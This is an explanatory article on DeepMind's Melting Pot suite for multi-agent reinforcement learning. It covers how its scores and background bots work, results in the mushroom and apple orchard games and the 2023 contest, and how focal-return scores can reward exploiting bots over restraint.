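Researchers can train agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by almost any method, such as sharing rewards among the agents or letting each agent see what the others see. The only firm rule is that they must not train on the test scenarios. During a test, each agent has only its usual view of the game.

In a blog post introducing DeepMind's *Melting Pot* suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons why a system that worked in development might fail in the world. For a self-driving car, the physical surroundings may differ, as in new weather, or the other drivers may behave differently. *Melting Pot* keeps the rules the same and changes the other players. The project page now lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios.

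The main score is the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents. If *m* of the players are focal and player *i* collects a total reward of *R<sub>i</sub>* in an episode, the score is

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The expectation averages over episodes and over which agents and bots fill the seats. If three focal agents collect 150, 90 and 60, the score is 100, regardless of what the bots collect.

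Raw scores from different games aren't comparable, so Agapiou and colleagues also rescale them within each scenario, giving the worst agent 0 and the best 1. The ends of the scale are usually set by an agent that acts at random and an agent called an exploiter, which trains directly on the test scenario to maximize its own reward. Ordinary entrants may not train on the test scenario.

Anyone can download the standard scenarios, so a careless or dishonest researcher could train on them. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a 2023 competition dealt with this. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios, but the final ranking used 51 new ones whose bots they could not inspect. The mushroom game was not among the contest's four substrates.

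### How the designers make the bots

The designers first decide how a bot should behave, then choose a training reward that produces that behaviour. Leibo and colleagues explain in the first Melting Pot paper that this is easier than the task the focal agents face. The game's software records events, such as one player zapping another, and the designers can attach a reward or penalty to any of them. For instance, they made bots that never zap by penalising them for firing the beam.

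When a behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward, the designers train a "puppet", a bot that can pursue several goals, and write a short script that switches between them. In Clean Up, one such bot cleans the river only while enough other players are cleaning.

The bots also have to work with unfamiliar agents, so the designers train them alongside agents likely to resemble those they will meet. The designers then watch each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

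This method can test for an ability that no agent has yet learned. Leibo and colleagues knew that agents rarely learned the trust that Commons Harvest: Partnership requires, so they could not train trusting bots directly. Instead, they penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, guard its own door and harvest its own half sustainably. Such a bot is a reliable partner for a focal agent that does its part, even though the bot has no general grasp of trust.

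Among the mushroom bots, cooperators prefer green mushrooms and defectors prefer red ones, and neither type changes its preference in response to how others behave. A focal agent therefore can't get defectors to cooperate by cooperating itself, as it could with the Clean Up bot. Agapiou and colleagues don't say how strong the bots' preferences are, so the calculations below assume that each bot eats only its preferred colour.

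### Why an agent can meet its own copy

For the mushroom game, Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents at a time, one for each seat, for a billion steps each. In training they drew agents without replacement, so all five played in every episode and no agent played with a copy of itself. In the tests they drew with replacement, so each focal seat could go to any of the five agents, regardless of which agents filled the other seats. With three focal seats, there is a 52 percent chance that at least two go to copies of the same agent.

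This rule penalises groups that depend on a fixed division of labour. Suppose four of the five agents eat only reds and the fifth eats only greens. The green-eater is always present in training, but in a test with three focal seats it is missing from 51 percent of episodes. Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted agents that can do any job and take up whichever one the others leave undone.

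The tests can put copies of an agent in the same game, so Madhushani and colleagues had their agents play with copies of themselves in half of the training episodes. They didn't do this in every episode because an agent that only played with copies would face distorted incentives.

The first release of Melting Pot also had universalization tests, which fill every seat with copies of one agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. An agent that eats only reds can do well among green-eaters, but five copies of it would soon use up the mushrooms on the map. The four mushroom scenarios don't include a test of this kind, although three copies of one agent will fill the focal seats in 4 percent of episodes with three focal players.

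### What each mode asks

Resident mode tests whether a group's way of cooperating survives the arrival of a few outside bots. The agents may have learned in training to expect that enough of their companions will eat greens, or that nobody will take the last apple, and the bots can break that expectation. Visitor mode tests whether a newcomer can work out how the majority behaves and respond well without further training.

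In Allelopathic Harvest, another Melting Pot game, visitors can do better by going along with the residents' choice of berry than by pursuing their own favourite. Sixteen players tend 348 berry plants of three colours, and each colour ripens faster the more plants there are of it. In one visitor scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green. The visitors get a reward of 2 for each red berry and 1 for any other. But berries ripen three times as fast when every plant is green as when the colours are evenly mixed. A visitor with an equal share of the berries therefore gets 3 units of reward from the all-green field for every 2 it could get from the mixed one, even if all its berries in the mixed field were red.

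In the mushroom game, a visitor has to observe what the majority does just as carefully, but it usually gains by doing the opposite, as in the game of Chicken.

The number of agents from the focal population matters because a habit that is harmless in one player can do serious damage when many players have it. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a shared resource that can withstand one greedy user but not many. A population must do well in both resident and visitor modes to get a high overall score.

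### One visitor among mushroom-eaters

As shown earlier under the three-spore rule, the number of red mushrooms holds steady if at least a quarter of all meals are green or blue. Whether a group reaches this threshold depends on how many players eat green and how long they freeze while digesting. The next table gives the percentage of meals that are green when the other players eat only reds. The first column of percentages assumes that everyone eats at the same rate. The other two assume a five-step walk to each mushroom, plus a digestion time of 5 steps (from the Melting Pot 2.0 report) in one column and 10 steps (from Madhushani and colleagues) in the other.

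| Green-eaters out of five | Equal eating rates | Five-step freeze | Ten-step freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 60% | 43% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 57% |

In the first mushroom scenario, one focal agent visits four cooperators. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a successful visitor exploits the bots by eating reds when it can find them and greens otherwise, and may earn more than they do. The table supports this, because four green-eaters keep the group far above 25 percent at any of the three eating rates. On the earlier invented map, with its ten-step freeze, the visitor earns more than twice as much by eating reds as by eating greens. Reds also appear faster than one player can eat them, so the visitor would rarely need a green.

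In the second scenario, one focal agent is the visitor among four defectors. Agapiou and colleagues say the visitor has to balance reds and greens to keep the mushrooms from running out, and they expect it to earn less than the defectors.

A visitor that eats only greens still can't bring the group up to the threshold. It accounts for a fifth of the meals at equal eating rates, and only about a tenth with digestion. On the invented map, one green-eater extends how long the reds last from 80 steps to 400 at equal eating rates, but only to 160 with a five-step freeze and 133 with a ten-step freeze.

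Some reds keep appearing after the original stock has gone, because each green the visitor eats eventually leads to about three more reds. The bots therefore live on these reds as long as the greens last. Since nobody else eats greens, the visitor must reach more than five sixths of the new ones before they spoil, which could be difficult for one player on a large map.

The visitor can get more reward by eating reds before it switches to greens. If it eats only greens on the invented map, it gets about 27 in 1,000 steps. If it eats reds for the first 50 steps and then switches, it gets about 35, because it collects some of the reds that the bots would have eaten anyway. Waiting until step 80, when the reds are almost gone, would raise this to about 41 if the greens lasted. But switching that late is risky because uneaten greens spoil after 100 steps, and the visitor would have time to eat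 only one or two before the rest disappeared.

Eating orange mushrooms to push the bots towards greens seems unlikely to work. The designers warn that a visitor that eats only reds will exhaust the map, which wouldn't happen if the defectors reliably ate greens whenever reds were scarce.

### Three residents and two outsiders

In the third scenario, two cooperator bots join three focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal agents can eat only reds, because the bots will eat enough greens to keep the mushrooms from running out. If all five ate at the same rate, 40 percent of the meals would be green, well above what is needed. With the five-step freeze given in their report, the green share is exactly 25 percent, which is just enough. With the ten-step freeze, it falls to 18 percent and the reds decline.

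The fourth scenario replaces the cooperators with two defectors. The residents again have to balance their diet, but they shouldn't all eat greens, because the defectors would then collect the reds that the residents' meals produce.

The table below gives the average reward of the three residents on the invented map with a ten-step freeze, assuming that each resident eats only one colour.

| Residents eating green | Joined by two cooperators | Joined by two defectors |
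|---|---|---|
| 0 | 213 | 16 |
| 1 | 213 | 73 |
| 2 | 173 | 107 |
| 3 | 133 | 80 |

With two cooperators, the residents earn the same average whether none or one of them eats greens. If one resident spends about 30 percent of its time eating greens and the rest eating reds, the reds last and the average rises to 241. With a five-step freeze, the residents do best by following the designers' advice and eating only reds.

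With two defector bots, the three residents earn the most when two of them eat green and one eats red. Only 18 percent of the meals are then green, so the stock of reds still shrinks. If the third resident also ate green, the stock would hold steady, but the residents' average would fall from 107 to 80 because the bots would get all the reds. Meeting the one-quarter threshold for green meals keeps the reds from running out, but it doesn't always earn the residents the most.

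The residents also have to settle who gets to eat red, and they can't arrange this before the game. Suppose a population has three agents that eat only greens and two that eat only reds. Random draws produce the best combination in 43 percent of episodes, and the average reward is about 86 instead of 107. Agents could close this gap if they watched one another and ate red only when two others were already eating green. The sampling rule is meant to encourage this flexible division of labour.

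Madhushani and colleagues describe the last two scenarios as having two focal agents and three bots, but they label both as resident scenarios, in which focal agents are the majority. The Melting Pot 2.0 report gives three focal agents, which fits that definition and is more likely to be right.

The difference would affect how the agents should play. With three cooperators, both focal agents could safely eat reds even under the ten-step freeze, because a third of all meals would be green. With three defectors, two focal agents on the invented map would earn an average of 62 if one ate green and 53 if both did.

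### Driving off over-harvesters

In the mushroom game, residents can make up for greedy outsiders by eating more green mushrooms. This doesn't work in the apple orchard, where a patch never recovers after somebody takes its last apple. Outsiders can take any apples the residents leave, so the residents have to keep the outsiders away as well as hold back themselves.

The open orchard in Melting Pot 2.0 has two scenarios, both in resident mode. In each, two bots join five focal agents. Both pairs of bots harvest unsustainably, and they needed no special training to do so. In one scenario, the bots are quick to fire the beam because they trained alongside others that were rewarded for zapping, and they are also experienced at dodging it. In the other, the bots are pacifists and do not zap.

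For both scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the residents harvest sustainably and zap any bot that comes too close to a patch. This defence should be easier against the pacifists. A hit removes a bot only briefly, so the residents have to keep watching.

The walls on the Closed map make the rooms easier to defend. In one visitor scenario there, two focal agents start inside the rooms and five pacifist bots try to get in. The focal agents count as "visitors" only because they are outnumbered, even though they start with the best territory. In another scenario, the bots also zap, but they harvest sustainably if they gain control of a room. A focal agent that loses its room to one of these bots loses its source of reward, but the apples are not depleted.

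The Partnership map adds a test of working with a stranger. In one scenario, a single focal agent plays with six of the "good partner" bots, so it has to share a room with a bot it has never met. In the resident version, five focal agents play with two of these bots, and both players who start in the room are focal, so they only need to cooperate with a familiar partner.

Factory of the Commons poses a similar problem with three players, two kinds of machine and a limited supply of blue cubes that never grow back. One machine turns a cube into an apple and another cube, so a player can use it indefinitely. The other turns a cube into two apples but doesn't return a cube.

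A player with several cubes to itself should use up all but one. Suppose it has ten cubes and time to use a machine 100 times. It gets 100 apples if it uses only the sustainable machine, and 20 if it puts every cube in the other machine. If it puts nine cubes in the other machine for 18 apples, then uses the last cube in the sustainable machine 91 times, it gets 109. Agapiou and colleagues recommend this plan for a lone focal agent visiting two bots that use only the sustainable machine, because the bots replace the cubes they use.

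If the two bots use only the wasteful machine, the visitor should keep a cube for itself and work out of their sight. When two focal agents are the residents and face one wasteful bot, they can run the sustainable machines and protect the shared supply by pushing the bot away from the remaining cubes, since the game lets players grapple and shove one another.

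## How do trained agents fare among strangers?

Agents that show restraint with each other usually lose much of the benefit when greedy strangers join them. In the apple orchard, the agents that do best leave some apples so the orchard can regrow, and drive off players who would take them. In the mushroom game, selfish agents cope best with strangers if they have trained with partners of varying skill. They then score almost as well as agents trained directly on the tests.

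### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues tried three learning algorithms on the games in Melting Pot 2.0. The actor-critic baseline (ACB) is a standard method in which one part of a neural network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. V-MPO uses the same network with a different learning rule. OPRE ("options as responses") is designed for multiplayer games. It switches between 16 learned patterns of behaviour, and during training it can use what the other players see. The team trained each algorithm three times on every game, for a billion steps each time. They also trained prosocial versions, which learned from the group's average reward.

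ACB scored highest on average, followed by V-MPO and then OPRE. A year earlier, ACB had come last of the three. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB rose mainly because they gave it a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had. They did little tuning and offer the scores only as a rough guide to what ordinary methods achieve, so the ranking is weak evidence of which algorithm deals best with strangers.

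Selfish agents did better than prosocial ones across the whole suite. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward, which can leave some agents idle. But prosocial agents did best on two of the orchard maps, Open and Partnership, and in Clean Up they were the only agents to do clearly better than chance.

### Generous agents in an open orchard

The first Melting Pot paper, by Leibo and colleagues, reports how prosocial agents fare among strangers. The table compares the average reward of selfish and prosocial V-MPO agents with that of agents acting at random.

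| Map and company | Selfish | Prosocial | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, own group only | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Open, easier test with bots | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Open, harder test with bots | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Closed, own group only | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed, three tests with bots | 81.2 to 96.8 | 4.7 to 26.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

On the open map, the prosocial agents earned four times as much as the selfish ones when each played with its own group. Among bots, the prosocial agents' earnings fell by 63 percent in the easier test and 80 percent in the harder one. The prosocial versions of the other two algorithms followed the same pattern. All three did at least as well as their selfish counterparts in the easier test but worse in the harder one.

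The selfish agents earned about 16 whoever they played with. They strip the orchard themselves, so a stranger can do little further damage. Their steady score is little evidence of social skill, since agents acting at random earned nearly twice as much in their own group.

The result reverses on the closed map, which has defensible rooms. There the selfish agents earned far more than the prosocial ones and kept at least four fifths of their earnings among strangers. They had probably learned to guard a room. An agent that shares everyone's reward has less reason to do this, because it loses nothing when another member of its group picks the apples. It therefore gets little practice at keeping others out and is unprepared for a bot whose reward it does not share.

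A high score among strangers can therefore come from restraint, from defending territory, or from having been greedy all along.

### The four mushroom tests

For the mushroom game, Agapiou and colleagues published learning curves instead of a table of final scores. One panel shows the agents' reward in training, and four more show how saved versions of the same agents did in each test over the course of training. An agent trained directly on the test beat the random agent in all four. Agapiou and colleagues also do not include the mushroom game among those where they say the baselines failed to cope with strangers at all.

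The earlier calculations for the invented map suggest what to look for in each test. An agent that always eats reds does very well among cooperators and badly among defectors, whether it is a resident or a visitor. Being a resident matters more to an agent that eats greens. Among defectors, three residents that eat greens earn five times as much as three that eat reds, because they also share the reward from one another's meals. A lone visitor that eats greens earns less than twice as much as one that eats reds.

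Selfish agents that begin training in a five-player group usually learn to eat almost nothing but reds. If they do the same in the tests, they should score near the top of the scale with cooperators and near the bottom with defectors, which would put their average in the middle. A middling average is therefore not evidence that an agent adjusts to the agents it plays with.

### Practising against different partners

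Madhushani and colleagues tried to produce agents that do adjust. They trained selfish agents alongside bots that had stopped learning, so that the agents would find the best response to them. Some agents trained with bots that had different social value orientations (SVO), and others with ordinary selfish bots.

They also tried a method called fictitious co-play, which adds earlier versions of the same bots. Each bot then appeared in three versions, taken from near the start of training, from when it first reached half of its final reward, and from the end. The table gives the average rescaled score over the four mushroom tests.

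| Training | Final versions of the bots only | Earlier versions added |
|---|---|---|
| With SVO bots | 0.619 | 0.764 |
| With selfish bots | 0.612 | 0.846 |

Ordinary selfish agents, which had no such training, scored 0.660. Agents trained on the tests themselves scored 0.900.

Varying the partners' motives made almost no difference when the agent met only fully trained bots. Adding less skilled versions raised the score by 0.145 with SVO bots and by 0.234 with selfish ones. The best agent had never practised with a generous bot, yet it came within 0.054 of agents that had practised on the test. The averages come from only three training runs, so the two highest-scoring methods could easily swap places. The gain from less skilled partners is more convincing because it appeared with both kinds of bot.

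The best agent in each test scores 1, and agents trained on the tests averaged 0.900 across the four. In at least one test, then, they lost to an agent that had never seen that test. One possible reason is that an agent learning from scratch among defectors is tempted early on to eat reds, like any other beginner, and may never find out what greens are worth.

### Why less skilled partners may help more

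Madhushani and colleagues suggest that agents do better if they have met both less and more proficient partners. Meeting partners with different motives did not have the same effect, which may be due to how the researchers chose the partners.

Each training game used four bots from a set of five. Three of the five SVO bots had high angles and ate more greens and blues, so every game included at least two of these. An agent that trained with SVO bots therefore never played in a group where no other player gave weight to others' rewards. Yet two of the four tests surround it with defectors or add two of them.

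The earlier versions bring the number of possible partners to 15. If each was equally likely to appear, about 9 percent of games would have included no high-angle bot except perhaps one from the very start of training. Such a beginner wanders, eats whatever it bumps into and lets many mushrooms spoil. In such games, the agent has to find food on a poorly kept map and perhaps restock it. This is useful preparation for playing with defectors, which also neglect the green mushrooms, though by preference rather than from lack of skill.

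The same reasoning could explain why the selfish bots gained most from having earlier versions. Their final diets were all similar, so an agent that met only the final versions had seen just one kind of co-player, while the SVO bots already offered some variety.

Another weakness of this training is that the agent practised only with bots, but in the resident tests Madhushani and colleagues had it play alongside a copy of itself. Two copies that see plenty of reds may both decide to leave the greens to somebody else. The ordinary selfish agents had spent half of their training games with copies of themselves, which may be why they scored slightly higher than agents that trained only with fully trained bots.

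In the three two-player games that Madhushani and colleagues also tested, however, adding earlier, less skilled versions as partners changed the average score by less than 0.05, and usually lowered it. A weak partner in those games affects one exchange at a time, whereas a group of weak partners in the mushroom game changes the food supply for the rest of the episode.

### When learning to respond becomes constant defection

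In the two-player games, agents collect green or red items and then meet to exchange rewards. Holding mostly green counts as cooperating, and holding mostly red as defecting. Let *p* be the probability that the partner cooperates. With the rewards Madhushani and colleagues used, an agent can expect the following from each meeting.

| Game | Cooperate | Defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4*p* | 2 | Cooperate if *p* is above 1/2 |
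| Chicken | 2 + *p* | 5*p* | Cooperate if *p* is below 1/2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3*p* | 1 + 4*p* | Always defect |

In Stag Hunt and Chicken, an agent has to know what its partner is like before it can choose well. Agents that trained with SVO bots met both cooperators and defectors and learned to tell them apart. They tended to copy their partners in Stag Hunt and do the opposite in Chicken. Agents that trained with selfish bots did not learn this. In Stag Hunt, for example, those bots always defected, so the agents did too.

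In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more at every value of *p*. Each SVO bot in this game had learned either to cooperate or to defect, regardless of what its partner did. An agent playing with these bots had no reason to cooperate with any of them, so it still learned to defect all the time, even with varied partners.

That policy fails against partners that respond to the agent's moves. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds against a tit-for-tat player, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. Constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while constant cooperation earns 30. Six of the ten kinds of partner in these tests respond to what the agent does, which the agent had never experienced with its training bots.

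Even where agents learned to adjust to their partners, it added little to their scores. In Stag Hunt, agents trained with SVO bots scored 0.876, compared with 0.850 for ordinary selfish agents. In Chicken, the agents that adjusted to their partners scored 0.696, compared with 0.745 for those trained with selfish bots. Many of the test partners in Chicken mostly defect, and every agent did about equally well against them. The agents trained with selfish bots did better against partners that cooperated about 40 percent of the time.

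The mushroom tests resemble Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the bots in them don't respond to the agent. Training with bots that never respond is therefore less of a handicap for these tests, provided that the training bots' diets vary enough.

In a later paper, *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents adjust more quickly. Their method stored many kinds of partner behaviour and used a second neural network to reset part of the agent's policy according to what its current partners were doing. They tested it in one scenario from each of six Melting Pot games, including Clean Up but not the orchard or mushroom games. In Clean Up it earned 233, compared with 152 for the best of three rival methods. In Stag Hunt its reward fell from 14.6 to 7.9 when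 they removed the varied partners and to 7.0 when they removed the second network, so both seem to matter.

### What won the 2023 contest

The Melting Pot contest tested a wider range of approaches among strangers. Its four games were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory, in which players claim walls by painting them. The contest did not include the mushroom game or the apple orchard. Trivedi and colleagues report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation and 8 of them beat the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline.

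The winning team wrote a set of rules for each game instead of using learning agents, and improved the rules by watching where they failed. In Territory, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so any neighbour that didn't perform the routine had to be a bot. The agents then avoided the bots' line of fire and attacked when they had an opening.

Other agents exploited helpful strangers. In a Clean Up test with a bot that cleans only when others do, some focal agents lined up at the start to identify one another. One of them then cleaned just long enough to get the bot to start cleaning, and left to eat apples. In a Territory game with a single bot, two focal agents eliminated it first and then shared the land peacefully.

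Teams with high scores often left the bots with poor returns, and this effect was stronger with hand-written rules than with learned policies. The agents cooperated with players they recognised as their own and treated everyone else as targets to exploit or as obstacles, which dealt with the problem of strangers but not in the way the organisers wanted.

Trivedi and colleagues also labelled each test by what it demanded, including whether the focal agents were residents or visitors, and used the labels to predict scores. The visitor-mode label was one of the three most useful predictors. The winning team was generally very good at visiting, defending itself and adapting, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was the weakest of the eight teams they profiled. The top two teams ranked high because of a few games and did badly in others, so a high overall rank did not mean a team could handle strangers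 in general.

One of the learning teams found that agents trained without rivals picked up bad habits in Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest. Its agents improved when it trained them alongside players that simply collected food. Training with fairly crude players also helped in the mushroom game.

### Holding back and standing guard

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much higher scores on the open orchard than any of the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines. The method changes what an agent learns from its own experience. Most modern algorithms calculate an "advantage" for each action, which is how much better things turned out than the agent expected, and make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage alignment replaces agent *i*'s advantage at step *t* with

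$$A_i^{*}(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_i(k)\Big)\sum_{j\neq i}A_j(t)$$

The sum in brackets is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for the agent, and it then learns to favour actions that help the others. If things have gone worse than expected, it learns to favour actions that hurt them. The weight β sets how strongly this affects learning. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. Calculating the extra term requires access to the other players' rewards, which Melting Pot allows during training but not in the tests.

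In a bargaining game from the same paper, agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did well together but let selfish agents exploit them. Advantage alignment agents cooperated with one another and stopped cooperating with players who always took as much as they could.

In the open orchard, five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy bots. On a scale where a random agent gets 0, the copies scored 1.78 when the bots used the beam and 1.48 when the bots were pacifists, averaging 1.63. None of the other methods averaged more than 0.94, and an agent trained on the tests got 0.83. The copies kept more apple patches alive, and for longer, than agents trained with a standard algorithm on either individual or summed rewards.

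Part of the lead may come from how the agent was chosen. Its score of 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, whereas Agapiou and colleagues averaged their baselines over three. The training also closely resembled the test, with five current agents always playing alongside two older versions of themselves, the same numbers as in both scenarios. The rules allow this, and it again gave the agents less skilled partners to practise with, but it makes it harder to tell how much the new learning rule contributed.

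Changing β gives better evidence of what works among strangers, because the rest of the method stays the same.

| Weight β | What the agents usually learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Eat apples as fast as possible | Greedy harvesting |
| 1 | Guard a patch with the beam and pick with moderate restraint | Best score among strangers |
| 2 | Circulate along set paths and leave some apples in every patch | Highest return in their own group, poor score among strangers |

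The agents with the highest weight solved the commons problem by sharing the whole orchard and leaving enough to regrow, but they had no defence against players who did not do the same. The prosocial agents of 2021 lost most of their harvest in this way. Agents with a weight of 1 gave up some of the group's potential harvest but gained protection from the bots.

More recent orchard experiments are hard to compare with these scores because researchers have changed the beam. In *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026), a beam hit removes a player for as long as it did in the original 2017 orchard. This makes guarding easier than in Melting Pot 2.0, so success in this version might not carry over to the standard tests.

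An agent that sees only part of the map also needs memory to work out which players are overpicking, but Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with memory harvested less than agents without it, even when no strangers were involved. Doubling the training hardly helped their own agents, and in one version the agents ended up fighting each other with the beam. Only an agent that could see the others' true rewards during training kept improving.

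Both standard tests on the open orchard are in resident mode, so the success of guarding a patch applies only to residents facing greedy newcomers. A lone visitor that guards a patch might join six players who already harvest carefully, and it would then fire at neighbours who would have left the last apple anyway.

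## What does a high score say about restraint?

A high score shows that the focal agents earned a lot, but not whether they showed restraint. Melting Pot's main score, focal per-capita return, excludes what the background bots earn. An agent can therefore score well either by preserving the shared stock or by exploiting bots that preserve it.

### When taking more raises the score

Suppose one focal agent joins four bots in the mushroom game. In one episode it eats 100 red mushrooms, so it gets a reward of 100 and the bots get nothing. In another it eats 60 green mushrooms, so the agent and each bot get 24, for a total of 120. Leaving aside what it gets from the bots' meals, the agent scores higher in the first episode, even though the group gains more from the second.

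This conflict depends on how many players are focal. If *m* of the five players are focal and one of them eats a mushroom, the score rises by

$$\text{red: } \frac{1}{m}\qquad\qquad \text{green: } 0.4\qquad\qquad \text{blue: } \frac{0.75\,(m-1)}{m}$$

With one focal agent, eating a red adds 1 to the score, a green 0.4 and a blue nothing. With three, a red adds 0.33, a green 0.4 and a blue 0.5. The immediate reward therefore favours eating reds in the visitor tests and blues in the resident tests.

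Digestion and regrowth also affect the score. On the invented map used earlier, which has a ten-step freeze, a visitor among four green-eating bots would get the following in 1,000 steps.

| What the visitor does | Visitor's score | Return of each bot | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats only reds | 307 | 107 | 733 |
| Eats only greens | 133 | 133 | 667 |
| Stands still | 107 | 107 | 533 |

Here the red-eater has the highest score and also gives the group its highest total, because it eats reds that the bots leave and loses no time to digestion, but it does nothing for the bots. The visitor that doesn't move gets four fifths of the green-eater's score, all of it from the bots' meals.

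In other games, the best-scoring behaviour does reduce the players' total score. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. One test pairs the focal agent with a bot that collects only its own colour. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal agent maximises its score by ignoring colour. Each coin it takes of the bot's colour raises its own score by 1 and lowers the pair's total by 1.

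In a Clean Up test, by contrast, three focal agents join four bots that clean a lot and rarely eat. The focal agents should spend all their time eating apples, because the bots already keep the river clean and more cleaning would waste time. In both games, agents can score high by contributing nothing, but this makes the group worse off only in Coins.

### Why the score leaves out the bots

The designers wanted one clear measure for comparing algorithms across all their games. Agapiou and colleagues explain that collective return would not work because it is always zero in zero-sum games. In rock, paper, scissors, one player wins what the other loses, so the total doesn't measure how well anyone played. This is a good reason not to use collective return for the whole suite, but researchers can still report it for the mushroom game and the orchard.

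The 2023 contest was more ambitious. Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked teams only on the focal agents' return. They tried to compensate by choosing tests in which an agent could achieve a high return while promoting social welfare. But agents could also do well without helping anyone, and several leading teams left the bots badly off. The organisers had not expected hand-written rules to exploit the distinction between focal agents and bots. They concluded that several measures of welfare would have discouraged this.

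Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the organisers' labels for what each test demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention, to look for the abilities behind the contest scores. For each entry, Tešić and colleagues estimated a probability θ<sub>*j*</sub> of meeting demand *j*, and a base chance ρ that applies when a demand is absent. The expected score in a test, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

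$$\Lambda=\prod_{j=1}^{7}\big[(1-\delta_j)\,\rho+\delta_j\,\theta_j\big]$$

where δ<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the test makes demand *j* and 0 if it doesn't. For example, an entry with a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.6 should score about 0.70 in a test with none of the seven demands and 0.44 in one that demands only reciprocity.

The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances of success, meaning they did well when a test did not call for abilities such as reciprocity and following conventions. Some lower-scoring entries were better at both. The contest ranking was therefore a poor guide to which agents cooperated best.

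The ability estimates also have weaknesses. Tešić and colleagues used only seven of the 16 demands, dropping duplicates and any that were associated with higher scores, and some demands appeared in few tests. The estimates also rely on focal returns. If a team earned a lot in a reciprocity test by exploiting the bot, its return would count as evidence of reciprocity.

### What rescaling hides

Agapiou and colleagues' rescaled scores, which run from 0 for the worst agent in a test to 1 for the best, come from this formula, where *x* is an agent's return:

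$$\text{score}=\frac{x-x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}}-x_{\text{worst}}}$$

Suppose the best agent gets a return of 120, a random agent gets 20, and a third agent gets 70. The third agent's score is 0.5. If the random agent's return were −380 instead, the same return of 70 would give a score of 0.9.

Something similar happened in Coins. The random agent's return was large and negative, while agents that defect on each other usually end up near zero, so all the trained agents appeared to do well. But when Agapiou and colleagues watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

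The top of the scale can also be too low. It is usually the score of the exploiter, which trains on the test itself. But in one resident test on the closed orchard map, where bots use the beam and harvest sustainably if they take over a room, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that some bots make a test too hard for an agent that starts with no experience. The top of the scale is then the best ordinary agent's score, which makes scores look better than they should. If the random agent and the exploiter both get 2, and two ordinary agents get 6 and 10, the ordinary agents score 0.5 and 1, even if a skilled group could have earned 80.

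In one set of cooking tests, the random agent did best because the bots were competent cooks and it got in their way less than the trained agents did.

Rescaling also affects averages across tests. One extra unit of reward adds 0.5 to the score if the best and worst agents' rewards differ by 2, but only 0.005 if they differ by 200. An average over the four mushroom tests, like those Madhushani and colleagues report, could therefore depend heavily on a test where all the agents earned similar amounts. Publishing the raw returns alongside the scores would let readers check for this.

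### What the other measures miss

Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the bots' return, since harm to the bots could indicate how the agents would affect people. This helps, but in the invented example above, each bot gets 107 whether the visitor eats reds or stands still. The bots can also earn a high return by exploiting the focal agents. If three residents eat only greens and two bots eat only reds, each bot gets 280 and each resident gets 80. Conversely, the bots in the orchard may earn little because the residents are defending the apples against overharvesting.

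Another option is equality, one of the four measures from Perolat and colleagues. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) still uses all four. But equality doesn't measure how much there is to share. On the invented map, five red-eaters exhaust the mushrooms and get 16 each, for a perfect equality score of 1. Three green-eaters and two red-eaters earn ten times as much in total, but their score is only 0.7.

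*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds measures of how much work players do for the public good and how evenly they divide it. If eating greens counts as work, the group with three green-eaters scores 0.6 for evenness. This score shows a division of labour, but not whether the red-eaters are taking advantage of it or eating reds that would otherwise go to waste.

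### Counting mushrooms and apples

Madhushani and colleagues counted the mushrooms of each colour that an agent ate, which describes its behaviour more directly than its score does. Percentages alone can mislead, since an agent that eats one green and then stands still has an entirely green diet. An agent may also eat greens only because faster rivals have taken the reds. Eating a green when a red is just as close is better evidence of restraint.

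Guo and colleagues measure willingness to sacrifice by counting only the blue mushrooms that agents eat. But eating more blues doesn't always mean a better result for the group. Agents with a social value orientation of 90° ate only about 12 blues, far fewer than agents with a common reward, and earned about as much. The count also leaves out greens, which can sustain the mushroom supply without any blues. Even the selfish agents ate a few blues, perhaps by accident or because nothing else was nearby.

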